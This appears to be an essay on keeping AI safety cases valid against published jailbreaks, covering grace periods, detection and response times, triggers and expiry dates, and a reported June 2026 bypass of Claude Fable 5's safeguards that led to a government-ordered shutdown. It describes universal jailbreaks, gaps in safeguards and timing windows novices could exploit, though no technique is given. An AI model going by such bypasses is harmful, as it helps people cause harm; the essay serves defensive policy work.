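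The maintained claim seems the most useful. A new attack doesn't make it false when published, and after the tests it fails only if the developer responds too slowly. The developer can practise responding and measure how long it takes. But the claim allows the model to be unsafe for up to ten days at a time. The developer also has to specify when the ten days begin. If they begin when the developer notices the attack, a developer could meet every deadline by not looking for attacks. They should begin at publication, or the claim should separately limit how long the developer can take to notice an attack.

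### Simulating a sudden jailbreak

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a hypothetical developer releases its model only if the estimated risk is below a threshold, and keeps testing the safeguards after release to maintain its claim about risk. If the developer predicts from an evaluation that risk will exceed the threshold, it has a one-month grace period to correct the problem by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month length arbitrary and use a simulation to check whether it is short enough.

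In the simulation, people begin attempts to cause harm at random times. Each attempt progresses at the slow rate the safeguards allow until a chosen day, when a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working completely. Attempts then continue from the point they had reached, at the rate an unprotected model allows. Clymer and colleagues run the simulation many times and plot the risk per year at each date. The risk levels off some months after release, climbs quickly once the jailbreak appears, and then levels off again at a higher value. With their example settings, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears.

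(Their printed pseudo-code counts the progress made before the jailbreak twice. If the plot uses the same formula, it overstates the risk, so the error is at least on the cautious side.)

The three months exist because attackers need time to finish their projects, even with the model's full help. The developer is safe if

detection time + response time < time to harm.

Detection time runs from an attack's publication until the developer learns of it. Response time runs from then until the safeguards work again or the developer cuts off access. Time to harm runs from publication until risk crosses the threshold. If time to harm is three months and response time is one month, the developer can take up to two months to detect the attack. Time to harm depends partly on how far below the threshold the risk started, so a developer that releases a model just under the threshold leaves itself much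 less time.

Clymer and colleagues list three assumptions behind the simulation:

- **A model whose safeguards have failed is as helpful as one that never had any.** This is cautious, since many jailbreaks make the answers worse.
- **Future progress depends only on the model and on how far the attempt has got.** Someone who has struggled for two months without help may have picked up practical skills along the way, and could then go faster than the simulation allows.
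- **The jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, or when.** If it did, risk could cross the threshold sooner.

Their uplift model also assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, so the simulation can't show harm that takes only days to cause, whatever settings the developer chooses.

### When a month is too long

The invented novices from the section on effort show how the condition can fail. They need 20 days of answers, plus either 60 days to find a jailbreak themselves or half a day to get a published one. If someone publishes a jailbreak today, everyone still searching can use it and begin asking questions. At 20 attempts a year, about 1.4 people are searching at any moment. Half of them will persist for another 20.5 days, and a tenth of those will succeed. That adds about 0.07 expected successes on a single day, as many as would normally occur in six months with the safeguards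 in place.

A developer prevents all of these if it restores its safeguards within 20 days. If it notices the jailbreak at once but uses a full one-month grace period, it prevents none of them, and newer attempts bring the expected total to about 0.1 by day 30. A month was easily short enough in Clymer and colleagues' simulation, but it is too long here because these novices work faster.

Novices also keep the answers they got before a repair, so short gaps in the safeguards can add up. Suppose a developer has two gaps, each lasting 12 days. Each is well short of the 20.5 days a novice needs, so the condition holds both times. But a novice who loses half a day at the start of each gap and then gets ten answers a day collects 115 answers per gap, or 230 in total, and he needs only 200. A maintained claim should therefore limit both the length of each gap and the total time that working jailbreaks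 are public over the length of a typical project.

For some harms, no realistic grace period is short enough. Clymer and colleagues leave threats that unfold within a few days as an open question, and cyberattacks may be among them. Techzine repeats a claim that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used Mythos to break into classified systems in hours rather than weeks. The NSA has skills that a novice lacks, so the claim is weak evidence of how long a novice would need, but it does suggest that the model can do its part of the work quickly.

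If time to harm is shorter than the fastest possible shutdown, watching for new attacks doesn't help. The developer then has to show before release that risk would be acceptable even if a working jailbreak were public. It can use the same kinds of argument as for attackers with private attacks. If it can't show this, it shouldn't make the dangerous capability generally available.

### Triggers, expiry dates and the power to switch off

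Engineers already maintain safety arguments for products that change after release. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that the safety case for an automated vehicle should always remain valid after deployment. Engineers choose measurable safety indicators and update the argument when a reading is bad, before the risk becomes unreasonable. They rely mainly on evidence from vehicles on the road. A developer guarding against jailbreaks also needs to look for evidence outside its own system, because a jailbreak that evades the monitor may leave no obvious trace in the logs.

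Cârlan and colleagues proposed a similar approach for frontier AI, called dynamic safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a review of Google DeepMind's case that a model is unable to scheme against its developers, recommends at least two kinds of condition. Re-evaluation triggers are events after which the developer must reassess the case, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a change in where the model is used, or new threat intelligence. Validity boundaries limit where the case holds, for example to a particular model version.

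For a claim about public attacks, the triggers could include an attack that was over the budget becoming cheap enough to fit within it, a universal jailbreak that works on a competitor's model in the same domain, or evidence that someone has used a jailbreak to do real damage. The developer should also act before an attack reaches the limit. In the example with three attacks, the strongest one for $1,000 got the model to fulfill 60% of requests, against a limit of 70%. If the developer had set an action level of 50%, it would already have been working on a repair when someone published the attack that reached 95%.

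If the conditions for updating a safety case are vague, the developer can decide afterwards that they haven't been met. Under its framework, Google DeepMind may update safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praises the monitoring but asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

An expiry date protects against events that no trigger catches. Suppose that attacks strong enough to break the limit appear at random, twice a year on average. A developer that tested its model today then has a 15% chance of facing at least one such attack within 30 days, and a 39% chance within 90. For the claim to have at least a 90% chance of still being true when it expires, the developer has to retest within about 19 days. An expiry date also makes the developer responsible for renewing the claim, rather than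 leaving critics to prove that it is out of date.

The interval between tests adds to detection time. If the developer retests weekly and needs ten days for a repair, a new attack can last 17 days, which is short enough for the hypothetical novices. With monthly tests, it can last about 40 days. Rerunning known attacks is easy to automate, but deciding whether a new forum post describes a real attack takes longer. A weekly rerun with a short daily search is therefore probably better than one large test every quarter.

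*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles to keeping a whole safety case current, including too much incoming evidence, the difficulty of updating the argument automatically, and a lack of common standards and tools. A claim about public attacks is one of the easier parts to update because its main result is a number, the share of requests that the strongest attack fulfils. Estimates of how many people intend harm would still need regular human review.

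Finally, the developer has to commit to restricting access if it can't repair the safeguards in time. Restricting access would hurt its business, so the people responsible may be under pressure not to do it. The developer should specify who can order a shutdown, what evidence that person needs, and what happens if they can't be reached. Clymer and colleagues suggest rehearsing the response before release. A drill using a realistic jailbreak submitted on a Saturday night would give a much better estimate of response time than a written plan.

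### How cryptographers retire an algorithm

Cryptographers have long rated algorithms by the best known attack. An algorithm has 112 bits of strength if the fastest known way to break it takes about 2^112 operations. The key's length sets only the maximum strength. Triple DES, an old cipher, can use a 168-bit key, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rates its strength at 112 bits because a known shortcut breaks it in about 2^112 operations.

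NIST also sets dates for retiring algorithms. It disallowed Triple DES for new encryption after 2023 but still allows people to decrypt old files. SHA-1, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint, has declined much more slowly. Finding two files with the same fingerprint should have taken about 2^80 operations, but in 2005 researchers described a way to do it in about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer. Other researchers produced an actual pair in 2017. In 2022, NIST announced that it would phase out SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

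Cryptography is a good precedent for tying a safety claim to public attacks and giving it an end date. An outsider can look up a cipher's current strength and retirement date, and nobody has to prove that the cipher is unbreakable. AI developers could publish the same two facts about a set of safeguards.

Jailbreaks give less warning than attacks on cryptography. SHA-1 users had 12 years between the theoretical attack and the first real pair of different files with the same hash, because cryptographers can calculate how much computing power an attack needs before anyone has it. No comparable calculation exists for jailbreaks, and often the first sign of a new one is that it works. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding a jailbreak come closest, but they apply to only one search method. An expiry date for safeguards therefore has to be weeks away rather than years.

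Retiring a system also requires a better replacement. SHA-1 users could switch to stronger functions that did the same job. A new AI model may have better safeguards but also more dangerous capabilities, so switching to it may not reduce the risk. But repairing a hosted model is much quicker than replacing a standard algorithm.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that passed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

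On Thursday evening, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that tested his access about once a minute. His access first failed at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order.

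Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow potential jailbreak wasn't reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It had seen the bypass reveal only a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of them, but every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work that its classifiers blocked as a safety margin.

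Government officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger and about the company's conduct. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays Politico's reporting, cites an unnamed official who said that the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings and believed there was enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), White House adviser David Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) also blames the company's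 handling of the concerns. Anthropic's side maintains that the government gave it a deadline but no details of the threat.

The government also had concerns besides the jailbreak. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust* reports that officials had been considering sanctions for weeks because Anthropic had given Mythos access to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 they had approved. One was a South Korean company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said it quickly revoked this company's access and did not withhold the company's name. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who linked the order partly to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign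 military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Amodei cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* adds that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

Many security professionals sided with Anthropic, and more than 80 executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to SC Media, they argued that models like Mythos are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the model had given the researchers help that defenders need and that it was supposed to give. Techzine also considered the jailbreak minor, although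 it admitted knowing few specifics. But it accused Anthropic of stoking fear about its own models and then trying to write the rules for the whole industry.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also more often blocks innocent coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

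### What an earlier claim could have settled

Suppose that, before release, Anthropic and the government had agreed on a maintained claim about cyber misuse. The claim might have covered any attack that a stranger could find, buy for $10,000 or build in a day from public parts. No such attack would get Fable 5 to do more than a stated share of a fixed set of harmful tasks that weaker, widely available models can't do. If one did, Anthropic would tell a named official within a day and repair the safeguards within two weeks. It would suspend access at once if the attack unlocked most of the tasks or if someone had used it to cause serious damage.

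The parties could then have asked whether Amazon's bypass was available to the attackers covered by the claim. Amazon had reported it privately, but a private attack still counts if a layperson could rebuild it in a day. Anthropic had called the bypass simple, which supported its case that the bypass was nothing special, but other people are also more likely to be able to find a simple bypass.

Next, they could have tested whether the bypass unlocked any of the agreed tasks. If Anthropic's results are right, it unlocked none, because weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. The claim would have remained true, and Anthropic would have had no duty to suspend the model. If the NSA had evidence that the same technique unlocked more, its staff could have run it on those tasks and shown that the claim was false. Either result would have been much more informative than an argument over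 whether the bypass was a jailbreak. Anthropic did compare the model with others, but published the detailed results only after the shutdown.

The two sides may also have been applying different standards. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, any bypass of such a capable model's safeguards is alarming, even if nobody has yet used it to get anything dangerous. This is partly reasonable, since Amazon's warning came only two days after release and someone might have found a way to extend the bypass. Anthropic thought the bypass should be judged by what people had obtained with it. If the two sides had agreed on a trigger, they would have had to choose between these standards in advance or adopt a compromise, such as an urgent two-day search for stronger variants after any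 bypass.

A deadline would have helped too. The episode lasted 19 days, from Amazon's call to the lifting of the controls. That is within a one-month grace period, so Clymer and colleagues' rules would have let Fable 5 stay online while Anthropic trained the new classifier. But 19 days is far too long if attackers could do serious damage in a few days. Since the shutdown took only hours, the parties could have agreed to suspend first and investigate afterwards for severe attacks, and to do the reverse for minor ones.

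But no claim about public attacks could have settled the whole dispute. Such a claim would not have covered a foreign intelligence service with its own methods, or a company that had access to Mythos 5 and didn't need a jailbreak. It also would not have resolved doubts about the Commerce Department's authority. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how people normally use these models. Officials who no longer trusted Anthropic might not have accepted its tests, so an independent body would have had to run them.

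Anthropic has since adopted parts of such an arrangement. It promises to begin preliminary measures immediately after confirming the most severe kind of jailbreak, to staff its main reporting channels around the clock, and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. Its post sets no limit on how long confirmation may take and no deadline for repairing less severe jailbreaks. Without these limits, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic will respond before harm occurs.

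Triggers can also discourage the reports they depend on. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the export controls could make AI companies less open with the government. If any reported bypass might take a product offline within hours, a developer has a reason not to look for one, and an investor such as Amazon has a reason to keep quiet about any it finds. Tying the response to severity and publishing the rules before release would make it safer to report a minor problem.
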